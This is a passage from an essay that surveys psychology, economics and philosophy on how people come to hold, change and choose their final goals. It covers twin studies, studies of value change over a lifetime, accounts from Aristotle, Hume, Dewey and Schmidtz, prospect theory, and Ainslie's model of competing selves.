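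Rigoli and Lennon use this conjecture to explain why people in different societies want different things. They suggest the structure of a society affects which rewards and punishments people experience and whom they see as similar to themselves. Their main example is a serf in medieval France, who owed part of his harvest to a lord who also ran the local court. If the lord punished him for disobedience, or he saw a neighbour punished, he might come to value obedience for itself. He might also learn this value from other serfs. He would probably not copy the nobles, despite their status, because people thought birth determined rank and so saw nobles as a very different kind of person. By contrast, most Americans today describe themselves as middle class, so a poor American may find it easier to see a rich one as a model.

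The example shows how the theory would work, but the serf's list of values is hypothetical. He might have obeyed only to avoid punishment, in which case obedience was just a means. Rigoli and Lennon also point to the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's people and left the surviving peasants with much more bargaining power against landlords. According to some historians, the peasants then came to want freedom, and they often revolted. But they may have wanted it all along and only then had a realistic chance of getting it.

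The theory helps explain why values can outlast the conditions that produced them. After a society changes, some people have new experiences and start to want new things, while those who copy the majority keep the old values. Rigoli and Lennon speculate that this happened in England at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when a few employers embraced innovation and many others kept to guild traditions. Copying could also preserve a taboo long after people have forgotten its purpose, especially if the taboo is easy to follow.

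### Praise and blame from people we love

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky (2005), in *Part II. Attachments and Goals*, proposed that children learn better methods through trial and error, but learn which goals are worth having through praise and blame from the people they are attached to. He imagined a girl called Carol playing with a cupful of mud. If her method fails, she tries another but keeps the same goal. If her mother scolds her, Carol feels that she should not have had that goal, and if her mother praises her, the goal comes to seem respectable.

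Minsky called people with this influence imprimers. He suggested that when Carol is older, she may wonder how they would judge her even when they are far away. His theory would explain why a parent's disappointment can hurt much more than a stranger's. But he offered it without experiments, and a simpler explanation is that Carol may give up mud to please her mother, which was already one of her goals.

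One way to test whether a child has taken on her mother's rules is to see what she does when her mother isn't there. In the 1990s, the psychologist Grazyna Kochanska left young children alone with toys they had been told not to touch, and with games they could win by cheating. Among children with fearful temperaments, those whose mothers disciplined them gently were better at keeping the rules. Gentle discipline made little difference among more fearless children, but those securely attached to their mothers were better at keeping the rules.

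At least for some children, this fits Minsky's idea that attachment helps children adopt their parents' standards. It is weaker evidence about final goals, since a child can obey a rule about toys without caring about it for its own sake. Genes may also contribute to the result, since a patient mother may find it easy to discipline gently and her child may have inherited her patience.

### What children share with their parents

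Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Everyone read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to be in charge, and rated how similar they themselves were to each person. Parents and children had only slightly similar values. Most correlations between them were between 0.05 and 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

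Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in the same home at the same time. If identical twins are more alike, their genes are therefore a likely reason. A simple way to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences, is to double the gap between the two correlations:

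heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

For example, children differed in how much they valued caring for others relative to their own success and power. The correlation was about 0.45 for identical twins and 0.22 for fraternal twins, and doubling the difference gives a heritability estimate of 0.46. Kandler and colleagues got 0.47 from a fuller model that included the parents.

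The parents' answers make it possible to test whether children also learn these values from them. A parent and child share half their genes, so a heritability of 0.47 would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.23 between them. The actual correlations were between about 0.1 and 0.2. This leaves nothing for the parents' example or teaching to explain. The averages for all eight values in the study were similar:

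| Source of differences between children | Share | Share after correcting for measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 26% | 37% |
| Parents' values, apart from genes | 1% | 1% |
| Overlap between genes and parents' influence | 1% | 2% |
| Other experiences that twins share | 7% | 10% |
| Experiences that twins do not share | 65% | 50% |

The estimates varied greatly between values. After the correction, genes accounted for about 60% of the differences in how much children valued achievement and independence, but none of the differences in how much they valued security. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of values, reports statistically significant heritabilities from 24.5% to 85.7% and generally weaker effects of the environment that family members share.

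This is strong evidence against the idea that children simply copy their parents' priorities, but parents could still matter a great deal, because the method detects only what makes children differ. Both generations in the German study ranked caring for others near the top and power at the bottom, and parents may well have taught nearly every child to do so. Parents may also teach values they don't hold themselves, as when an ambitious man brings up his daughter to be modest. And if a strict father makes one son obedient and the other rebellious, the model includes his influence in the experiences that twins do not share.

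Twin studies can also lead researchers to mistake the effects of culture for those of genes. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that if parents pass on culture in the same proportions as genes, researchers can't separate the two without data on families that have been split up, for example by adoption. Some evidence comes from DNA itself. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) calculated a score from genetic variants linked to neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, and found that the score was also related to people's values. This suggests that genes could affect values partly by making some people worry more than others.

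### Heritable values and the blank slate

Some critics say that theories of learned values, especially shard theory, revive the blank slate, the view that people are born with only a few simple drives and learn everything else. They point to evidence that genes account for about 40% of the differences in political values, and that religious belief, taste in food and vegetarianism are partly heritable.

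Shard theory's founders argue that many values can't be innate. For example, the genome couldn't directly make people fear death, because the idea of death doesn't form in a predictable place in the brain. Critics reply that this misunderstands evolution. Natural selection keeps the variants that happen to work, so genes can build eyes and spines without a plan of the finished organ. The critics argue that evolution could have shaped complicated desires in the same way.

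The heritability of vegetarianism is a good answer to the claim that genes cannot shape complicated wants, but it doesn't show that anyone is born with a goal of not eating meat. Some people may inherit a dislike of the taste of meat, and others a strong tendency to feel sympathy, and both could then learn to be vegetarians. Shard theory accepts that people have some innate rewards. If the strength of these rewards varies between people, the values they learn will be partly heritable. The twin studies are therefore strong evidence against a theory in which everyone starts out the same, but much weaker evidence against the view that people learn their values.

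Heritability also doesn't show that a goal is fixed. Suppose every serf in a village grows up under the same lord, with the same punishments and stories. Since their upbringings hardly differ, most of the differences in how much they value obedience will come from their genes, and heritability will be high. But if the lord loses his power, the whole village may become less obedient within a generation. Conversely, if genes made everybody want something to exactly the same degree, that want would have no heritability, because there would be no differences to explain.

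### How much values change over a lifetime

Most research on changing values uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges ten broad values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Openness to change (including independence and excitement) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (caring about other people and the wider world). Pleasure falls between openness and self-enhancement.

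Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. They compared how each person ranked nine of these values in 2008 and in 2020. The correlation between a person's two rankings averaged 0.61. It was at least 0.84 for a quarter of people, whose rankings had hardly changed, and below 0.47 for another quarter. Millennials, the youngest generation, changed most, with an average correlation of 0.48.

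Much of this apparent change is probably measurement error. Leijen and colleagues also checked whether the people who cared most about a value at one time still cared most about it later. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores averaged 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. If people's values hardly change in a year, the one-year correlation is below 1 mostly because their answers are imprecise. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 corrects for this imprecision and puts the true 12-year correlation at roughly 0.83, which would mean that values are quite stable but not fixed.

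Following the same people also helps to separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up at a particular time. In 2008, Millennials cared much more about excitement than people born before the Second World War. An estimated two-thirds of this gap closed over the next 12 years as the Millennials lost interest. Millennials also cared more about pleasure, but that gap did not close. *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, which compares people of different ages, also finds that older people care less about pleasure. The Dutch results suggest that the generations differed to begin with, so this pattern need not mean that people lose interest in pleasure as they age.

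Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed two groups of Germans, one for 18 years and the other for 26. They found that all four of Schwartz's broad categories of values changed until about the age of 40. On average, people came to care more about others and about conservation, and less about success and power. However, in the larger group (19,566 people), the researchers measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy relationship, so an increase may show that people were starting families rather than coming to care more about order or tradition.

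Major life events can also change people's values. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and his colleagues studied people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland. After moving, they cared more about security and the welfare of people in general, and less about power and achievement, though a later follow-up found these changes had partly reversed. In another study, Lönnqvist's group found that women who became mothers shifted towards conservation values. Leijen and colleagues report that graduating students came to care more about conformity and security, and less about pleasure and independence.

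It is harder to show that the events caused these changes. People choose whether to emigrate, have children or study, and those who do may already have been changing. Smallenbroek and colleagues found that Germans with a university-level education changed differently from those without one in how much they valued conservation and success, but university might not be the reason. They also describe a study of police trainees in England, which found signs that people choose training that suits their existing values and then come to hold those values more strongly.

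Schwartz's categories are so broad that a person can gain a new final goal without changing their answers. The bus driver might have ranked caring for others equally high at 20, when she had no children, and at 40, when she has two and wants them in particular to do well for their own sakes. A questionnaire would record no change, even though she would now give up almost any of her other goals for them.

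### Did her taste change, or her ear?

Stigler and Becker treat tastes as stable and the same for everyone. They would explain many of these changes by a change in the person's circumstances, including the skills and knowledge gained from past experience, which they call consumption capital.

Music is one of their main examples. In their model, a woman doesn't want hours of music as such. She wants music appreciation, which she produces by combining her listening time with her skill as a listener. Listening also adds to her skill, so each later hour gives her more appreciation. Suppose she has 10 free hours a week to divide between music and walking, and her utility is

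U = √(skill × hours of music) + √(hours of walking).

While her skill is 1, she does best to spend five hours on music and five on walking. After years of listening, her skill is 4, and she does best to spend eight hours on music and two on walking. Her friends think she has fallen in love with music, but her utility function hasn't changed.

A critic writing in Mises Daily, an economics publication, objects that this rules out changes in taste by definition. Most people who liked chocolate ice cream last year and like vanilla this year would say that their taste had changed. Saying instead that they have built up "vanilla capital" only renames the change, unless there is evidence of that capital besides the vanilla they buy.

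Researchers can get such evidence for music because they can measure skill separately from listening. They could test whether a listener notices when a melody returns in a different key, and check whether improvement predicts how much she listens later. The model also predicts that people will think ahead. A young woman will have longer to enjoy following string quartets than someone who expects to lose her hearing next year, so she has more reason to learn how. If listening simply made people fond of music, we would have no reason to expect this difference.

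Some evidence fits the idea that enjoying music is a skill. Italian survey data show that people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while others are more selective. Musical training may have taught the participants to enjoy more kinds of music, but people with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument.

The model is harder to apply to someone whose skill and interest move in opposite directions. A teenager who has played the violin for ten years may be better than ever at hearing what is good in a concerto but no longer care to hear one. In the model, more skill can lead her to listen less if she wants only a certain amount of appreciation and can now get it in less time. But then she should still enjoy a concerto when somebody puts one on. If she doesn't, Stigler and Becker would have to find something else that makes listening more burdensome,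 or a skill she has lost. Without independent evidence of either, the simpler explanation is that she has stopped wanting music.

The children who worked for plastic discs are another hard case, since watching others receive discs can hardly have made them better at enjoying discs. Stigler and Becker could say that the children had always wanted to keep up with their friends and had just found out how. That may well be true, and if it isn't, testing the children without their friends around could show this. Their claim that tastes are nearly the same for everyone is much harder to test, because if one person inherits a greater interest in achievement than another, Stigler and Becker could say that both have the same tastes and that one was born better at enjoying success.

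## Can people choose and revise their own final ends?

The children who came to want plastic discs never decided to want them, but adults sometimes seem to decide what to care about. A student chooses medicine over music, or a couple choose to have a child, and ten years later they would sooner give up almost anything else. If a final goal serves no further goal, it is hard to see what reason they could have had for choosing it.

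### Where reasons stop

People make bridles so that they can ride, and generals use riders to win wars. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, argued that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on for ever and desire would be "empty and vain". If the bus driver wanted her wage only for the rent, the rent only for some third thing, and so on without end, she would never get anything she wanted for itself. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, thinks Aristotle's claim looks false as it stands but is plausible about ordinary human lives, which is enough for a question about people.

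Aristotle also seems to conclude that everything people do serves one chief good. Many commentators have called this a fallacy. Reeve, who translated the book, compares it to reasoning that because each boy loves a girl, there must be one girl whom all the boys love. The driver might want her children to do well and also want to sing in a choir, neither for the sake of the other. Her two chains of reasons would then end in different goals.

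Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, defends Aristotle by reading the sentence as a conditional. Suppose there is one end, say happiness, for which a person wants everything else, and that she wants at least one thing for no further reason. That thing must be happiness, because she wants everything else for the sake of happiness. The argument is valid, but it assumes the single end that a sceptic would question.

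Vranas also finds a smaller gap in Aristotle's argument. A finite chain of reasons could run in a circle and never stop. For example, the driver might work to stay cheerful and stay cheerful in order to work. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe answer that if she wanted neither for itself, she could have both and still gain nothing she really wanted. Vranas replies that she might want one of them for itself as well as for the other's sake. But then the circle contains a final goal, so the argument still gives a good reason to think that people have at least one.

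Aristotle thought people had several final goals. He wrote that people would choose honour, pleasure and reason even if nothing came of them, though they also choose them for the sake of happiness. He also noticed that the same man may identify happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. If "happiness" is just a name for a life containing whatever a person wants for its own sake, everyone could want happiness and still have many final goals, with no settled way of trading one against another.

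### Hume's limit on reason

Hume agreed that reasons must stop somewhere and added that reasoning cannot choose where. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that reasoning discovers what is true, including what causes what. But learning that exercise improves health will not motivate someone who cares about neither. He also argued that a desire can't be inaccurate, because it doesn't represent the world. In his view, people can criticise a desire only if it rests on a false belief or if someone acting on it chooses means that won't work. He accepted that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

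Hume denied only that reasoning could produce a new final goal by itself, so his view still leaves room for change. In his example, a man longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and stops longing for it when someone convinces him that it isn't. Final goals can also change through habit, praise or experience.

Many people would say they have reasoned themselves out of wanting revenge. Hume would argue that a calm desire, such as love of life or kindness to children, outweighed a violent one, and that people mistake calm desires for reason because they barely feel them. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test because he could explain any apparent case of reason overcoming a desire in the same way.

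### Judging an end by what it costs

The American pragmatist John Dewey argued in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) that ends arise within activity, and that philosophers were wrong to place them beyond it, as a target lies beyond an archer. In his view, an end is a result that a person foresees while working out what to do, and it concludes her deliberation so that she can act. Afterwards, she can reassess the end by its consequences.

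The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a woman who loves ice cream and discovers that it gives her a stomach ache. She imagines giving it up, taking pills, or buying a lactose-free kind, and chooses the lactose-free kind because it tastes as good and pills would be a bother. She now wants something slightly different, and better understands why she wants it. For Dewey a value judgement is like a hypothesis, roughly "try it, you'll like it", and she tests hers by living with the results.

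Dewey called the relation between means and ends a continuum, because whatever a person achieves has effects of its own. He borrowed Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses whenever they want pork. Dewey thought nobody can sensibly value the pork without considering what it takes to get it.

Hume could accept all this. The villagers should stop because they also want houses, and the woman chose her new dessert by two standards she already had, that it taste good and not give her a stomach ache. Bad consequences give people a reason not to pursue something, but they may still want it for itself. Dewey's best reply is that the woman can also revise those standards on another occasion, in light of other standards she holds. That seems true of many people, and it counts against the idea that they have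 a fixed set of final goals. But there is still a difference between eating ice cream because you like it and eating it because a doctor told you to.

### Choosing a career

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz accepts that people reason from what they already want, and argues that they can choose final goals this way. His example is Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on a career. She satisfies that want by deciding to become a surgeon, and in time she pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieved it by acquiring another end.

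Schmidtz argues that a person's reason for choosing a goal can differ from her reason for pursuing it later, so surgery need not be a means to having a career even if Kate chose it in order to have one. If she had taken up surgery for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to go on. But her wish to settle on a career ended once she chose surgery, and her interest in surgery continued. Schmidtz says that he may have cultivated his own love of writing partly to get a university job, but it would be odd to conclude that he must lose the desire to write when he retires.

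A harder objection is that Kate may always want something to live for, and may pursue surgery and even love her husband for the sake of that. Schmidtz asks what would happen if her husband died in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only to have someone to live for, she should drop her devotion at once and look for a replacement, but she can't. Although the case is imaginary, grief of this kind is common, and it works as a devaluation test.

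Schmidtz recognises that it is for psychologists to find out how far choosing a goal helps to make it final. In experiments where people chose between holidays or household articles and then rated them again, their liking for what they had chosen rose only modestly. But the participants had not spent years working towards those things, and Schmidtz thinks that people grow into careers and marriages step by step.

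Kate can also choose well or badly. She might love jazz guitar, but if her friends find her playing intolerable, it will never give her the feeling of being good at something. A chess grand master may be perfectly satisfied with chess only because he has lost the ability to care about anything else. Often, though, comparing the options doesn't settle which one to choose. Schmidtz points out that the same is true of buying a car. At some point it makes more sense to pick one than to keep looking, and Kate may have to pick a career and hope to grow into it. Someone with the incomplete preferences of the would-be clarinettist could therefore choose sensibly without finding out which option she preferred.

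Schmidtz even thinks that all of a person's ends could come to support one another. The person starts with only an instinct to survive. She survives better if she has something to live for, so she has a reason to acquire final goals. Those goals then give her a reason to survive, because she can't pursue them if she is dead. Schmidtz concedes that she needs some initial desire, whether to survive or just to avoid boredom, and compares it to a launching pad that a rocket leaves behind. This is consistent with Hume's claim that reasoning needs a desire to work on. But a person could reason her way from one crude want to final goals that nobody gave her, and come to value the first want mainly as a means.

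Harry Frankfurt argued in 1992 that final ends are useful because they give people something worthwhile to do. Schmidtz quotes his example of a person who can do enormous good by pressing a button. Frankfurt thought a life spent pressing it would be less meaningful than a life devoted to some smaller good that took complex and varied work. On this view, people have reason to adopt ends partly for the sake of the activity of pursuing them. But Frankfurt also thought that people couldn't choose all their ends from scratch, because they can't consider how to live unless they already care about some things. Schmidtz agrees, and adds that these need not be the same things throughout their lives.

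### Making a vague end specific

The driver wants her children to do well, but she may not know what counts as doing well. When her son wants to leave school to play the drums, she may know exactly what will follow (little money, late nights, a great deal of joy) and still not know whether this is what she wanted for him.

Aurel Kolnai argued in 1962 that people deliberate about ends as well as means, and David Wiggins later gave cases like the driver's a central place. Someone who wants a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday usually has only a vague description of what she wants. Much of her thinking goes into deciding what would fit that description, and she may change it as she considers the possibilities. In a 1994 book, Henry Richardson developed this idea into a method for settling conflicts between ends. If the driver also wants to be honest with her children, and honesty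 about the drumming would crush her son, she can make either end more specific. She might decide, for instance, that honesty forbids lying to him but doesn't require her to volunteer every opinion. She then checks whether the new version fits with the rest of what she cares about.

Schmidtz doubts that choosing a specific version of an end amounts to thinking about the end itself. A man can consider whether to run two miles or ride his exercise bike without considering whether to get some exercise. Schmidtz is right about the man, because running and cycling both count as exercise before he starts thinking. The driver's case is different because she is deciding what counts as doing well. If she decides that it does not require a good salary, she will be glad about a future that would have disappointed her last year, though she has learned no new fact about it.

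Her other desires probably guided the decision, as a follower of Hume can say, but they may not have been definite enough to determine it. If they weren't, she could have decided the other way and been just as faithful to what she wanted before, and no utility function describing her final goals could have ranked the two futures until she had done the thinking.

### Goals that last as long as a game

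In games, people take up goals and drop them within an hour. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which a person wants to win because winning matters to her, from striving play, in which she takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. The striving player adopts an end for the sake of the means, the reverse of what people ordinarily do.

Nguyen's best evidence that striving play exists is what he calls stupid games, such as Twister. Falling over in Twister is fun, but only if the players are trying to stay up. Similarly, a woman who plays cards with her husband may try her hardest to win each hand but refuse to read a strategy guide, because she would then win every hand and spoil the evening.

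A player absorbed in a game seems to want to win for its own sake. She isn't thinking of any further purpose, and she would enjoy the game less if she were. Yet she drops the goal without regret when dinner is ready. Defenders of utility models have a good explanation, which is that she wants an enjoyable struggle all along and trying to win is a temporary policy for getting one. But an observer who saw only the game would infer the wrong final goal. Measuring what she found rewarding might not correct the mistake, because reaching a current goal seems to be rewarding in itself.

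People also invent goals that nobody has suggested to them. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space in one supermarket's car park. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) placed people in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to make up a single-player game with a scoring system. They got 98 usable games and translated each by hand into a small computer program. In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The program tracks what the player does, checks whether the conditions are met in the right order, and awards points.

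The games were mostly new arrangements of familiar parts. Ignoring which objects were involved, Davidson and colleagues found 126 different structures in the programs. The five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. The players also relied on common sense about objects. Many threw balls and stacked blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

The researchers then built a model that invents games. It learned to score programs on 89 features by comparing the real games with versions that the researchers had randomly damaged. It then repeatedly made small random changes to programs and kept the best-scoring program of each type. A hundred people rated a mixture of real and generated games without knowing which was which. When a generated game was of the same type as a real one, the raters found it about as human-like, fun and creative as the real games.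 When no participant had invented a game of that type, they rated it about 1.4 points less human-like on a five-point scale and about a point less fun to play.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the raters did not agree much with one another, which makes real differences harder to detect. Davidson and colleagues had also asked for games with scores, paid a bonus for following the rules, and left out a few games that were too unclear or complicated to translate, so it is not surprising that they could write the rest as programs. They acknowledge that they don't know how to write a program for wanting to do well in school, and being a good friend would surely be harder still. But the study makes it plausible that people can build a precise new goal in minutes out of parts they already have. A defender of utility models could call each program a small utility function,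 but it would only rank ways of playing one game. The player would still need some other way to decide whether to play it.

### Choosing to become someone else

Kate could try out her interest in medicine before committing to it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices don't allow this. Her main example is having a first child. A woman cannot know beforehand what it will be like for her, and the experience may also change what she cares about.

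Suppose a woman without children assigns a utility of 6 to staying childless and 4 to becoming a mother. If she has a child, she will come to assign 3 to childlessness and 9 to motherhood. She now prefers to stay childless, but she would prefer motherhood once she had a child. She can't decide by comparing the 9 with the 6, because the two utility functions have no common scale.

A defender of expected utility can say that a woman deciding whether to become a mother should use the utilities she has now. These may already account for how her future self would feel, and she can treat her ignorance of motherhood like any other uncertainty, perhaps by asking women who resemble her. This is a reasonable way to decide. Paul objects that a woman who relies on such reports no longer decides by her own sense of what her life would be like, and suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover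 who she would become. Either way, if she becomes a mother, her utility function will differ from the one she used to choose, so she does not have one fixed set of final goals throughout her life.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard doubts that people usually change all at once. She describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she hopes to come to love classical music. The music bores her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get to the end of a symphony. She can't fully explain why the music is worth the trouble, because only someone who already loved it could. Callard says the student acts on a proleptic reason, meaning a reason held in anticipation of a better one. The chocolate and the grade keep her going, but she would think she had failed if she got both and never learned to appreciate the music.

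In Schmidtz's account, Kate's reason for choosing surgery is her existing desire for a career. Callard thinks an existing desire can't fully account for the music student's reason, which lies partly in a value she has only begun to grasp. Hume could reply that she already wants to be a person who loves music, and that this desire explains everything she does. The two accounts predict different behaviour if she only wants to be thought cultured, since she should then stop as soon as she can pass for a music lover at parties. If she wants the love itself, Hume and Callard both expect her to carry on, and it is unclear what observation could decide between them.

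### Practices instead of goals

All these accounts assume that people have final goals and disagree about how they get them. In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals at all, and instead act within practices such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice includes ways of acting, standards for judging actions and the resources people need. Work that is good by those standards tends to lead to more good work. Grietzer writes mainly about how to design AI systems, but the argument rests on this claim about people.

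The main example is a research mathematician. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that good mathematics can mean many things, including an elegant proof, a clear explanation or a powerful theorem, and that good work of one kind tends to produce good work of the others. Someone thinking in terms of final goals would ask which of these are ends and which are means. If elegant proofs lead to powerful theorems, perhaps only the theorems matter, and valuing the proofs as well would count the same good twice. Grietzer instead concludes that when several good things keep producing one another, this is evidence that people are right to care about the whole they belong to.

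On this view, a mathematician promotes mathematics mathematically, which means she tries to bring about more good mathematics by doing good mathematics herself, not by bribing journal editors. Similarly, two friends talk openly to become closer, but talking openly is also much of what is good about being close. Grietzer asks where the good of friendship would be if the talk were only a means.

The obvious objection is that excellence in mathematics is itself a final goal. The mathematician wants to do excellent work, and may go on wanting to after she has tenure, a pension and every prize she could hope for. In the ordinary sense of wanting something for its own sake, the objection succeeds. Grietzer even concedes that a utility function could describe her, though an unnatural-looking one, and proposes one for qualities such as kindness. An action earns utility for how kind it is and for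 how much kindness it leads to later, with a limit on each amount and a lower limit on the second:

U = kindness of this action (at most 10) + value of later kindness (at most 3)

The limits here are only for illustration. Suppose a woman can spend the day visiting a sick friend, which scores 9 + 1 = 10, or training as a hospice volunteer, which scores 8 + 3 = 11. She will choose the training. But she won't humiliate someone to teach a crowd about kindness, because that scores at most 0 + 3 = 3, however many people learn from it.

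So Grietzer rejects only a narrower idea of a goal, as a state of the world that a person tries to bring about by whatever means work best. The mathematician doesn't treat the total amount of excellent mathematics as a goal of this kind. Someone who thinks Aristotle's philosophy is the greatest ever written doesn't have to say whether the universe would be better if it were filled with copies of ancient Greece, or how much a second copy would add. Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers. If that is right, a person can want excellent philosophy for its own sake without having a utility function that ranks every possible amount and arrangement of it.

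However, results do matter to people in a practice. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who offers the field of mathematics $100 billion if a leading mathematician will do some long division by hand. The calculation would have no mathematical value, but most mathematicians would surely do it anyway. They care about what happens to their subject as well as about working excellently in it, and a strange enough offer would let them help the subject without doing excellent work.

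Practices also compete for people's time. A mathematician whose father falls ill has to decide how many months to spend away from her research, and she can't settle that by the standards of good mathematics. Grietzer regards such conflicts as a serious problem and suggests that people handle them through virtues such as honesty and kindness, which apply to everything they do. The mathematician might well go home to her father out of kindness. Kindness would be less useful to Kate at seventeen, because she could be just as kind as a surgeon or as a guitarist.

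## Which models describe people better than a fixed utility function?

Whether one model of a person is better than another depends on what it is for. Suppose a bus driver's manager wants to know whether she will take an extra Saturday shift. He needs only a prediction, and "she will do what she did last month" may be good enough. That rule doesn't help her sister, who wants to know why the driver takes the shifts. A good explanation would also cover what the driver would do if the pay fell or her children left home. The rule also doesn't help a friend who is helping the driver decide whether to carry on, and who needs to know which of the driver's wants rest on mistakes and which she would be sorry to give up.

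### Utility with added terms

The smallest change to a utility model is to let utility depend on more things. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, a person judges outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what she has now. Losses typically matter more to her than equal gains, and she may treat small chances as larger than they are.

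Suppose a woman counts losses double and takes probabilities at face value. A coin toss that wins her $60 or loses her $40 is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 80 = −10 to her, so she turns it down. Now suppose she has just lost $40 and thinks of it as gone. She can have the $40 back, or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. She would end up with the same sums as before, but now none of the outcomes counts as a loss. The toss is worth 50 to her, more than the sure $40, so she takes it. No utility function over her final wealth fits both choices.

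To find out how much such additions help, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset (*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*). They had neural networks find the best utility curve that each theory allowed, rather than picking a formula by hand, and then tested it on about 1,000 pairs that the networks had not seen.

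| Model | What can affect a gamble's value | How often it picked the more popular gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Its own prizes, on a learned utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | The same, with distorted chances | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Both gambles, which together determine the curves used | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything about either gamble | 84.8% |

The plainest utility model came within four percentage points of a network with almost no restrictions, which is some support for utility models. But when Peterson and colleagues relaxed the restrictions one at a time and measured the errors more finely, the largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people look up a fixed value for each gamble.

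The mixture model is easier to interpret than the unrestricted network. It blends two utility curves, only one of which gives losses extra weight, and two ways of treating probabilities, only one of which exaggerates small chances. The blend depends on the pair of gambles, especially on how large the prizes are and how much they vary. So people seem to fear losses more in some problems than in others, though the model doesn't explain why.

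The researchers also tested 21 other well-known theories of risky choice, and none did better than prospect theory. The NOMIS Foundation quotes a commentary on the study that criticizes the field for "theoretical fragmentation, redundancy, and stagnation". Modellers can add terms for hunger, learning or a person's current goal, but each one brings the model closer to fitting any possible behaviour.

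### Several selves in one person

Another approach is to give a person several sets of preferences that compete. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Picoeconomics* (1992), described a person as a series of selves who bargain with one another over time. He thought that the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that, roughly as in

present value = size of reward ÷ (1 + days until it arrives).

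Suppose a late film is worth 60 to a woman on the night, feeling rested the next day is worth 100, and each value is divided by one plus the number of days she must wait. Ten days before the film, it is worth 60 ÷ 11 = 5.5 and the rest is worth 100 ÷ 12 = 8.3, so she plans an early night. On the night, the film is worth 60 and the rest only 100 ÷ 2 = 50, so she stays up. If each day's delay cut every reward by the same percentage, she would never change her mind like this.

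Ainslie thought that people resist temptation by treating one choice as a precedent for later ones. Someone tempted to stay up for a film might believe that tonight's choice will settle the next five nights. Five films are then worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 + 12 = 137 to her, and five good mornings are worth 50 + 33 + 25 + 20 + 17 = 145, so she goes to bed. Some evidence for this comes from a 2001 study by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, in which students chose larger, later rewards more often when they made a series of choices at once.

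A model that divides a person into competing selves over time explains why people make rules for themselves and why one lapse can feel so serious. It is less good at predicting what someone will do, because that depends on what they count as a precedent, and they can always decide that a lapse on a birthday doesn't count. It also gives a friend no way to decide which self to side with. A defender of utility functions could also argue that each self still maximises something. Shard theory also divides a person into competing parts, but by situation instead of by time.

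Other psychologists divide the mind into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. If a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but a few steps of working show that it costs 5 cents. More thinking doesn't always correct bias, though this model implies that it usually should. Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave people a table of invented results that was easy to misread. When the table was presented as being about gun control, skill with numbers could make people more biased towards their own politics, apparently because it helped them explain away an unwelcome answer.

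Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues think that a single process produces both quick and slow answers (*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, 2026). Slow answers differ only in taking more steps, and those steps can lead further from the truth.

### "What does a person such as I do?"

According to this theory, a person acts by predicting what someone like her would do in her situation, and then doing it. Leibo and colleagues compare the brain to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The inputs are what the person perceives, the memories this brings up, and the patterns she has absorbed from her culture, and the output is a likely next action.

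In the main example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and that she likes apples, and the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If there is a plate instead of the banana, she doesn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because that is part of the background knowledge she has absorbed.

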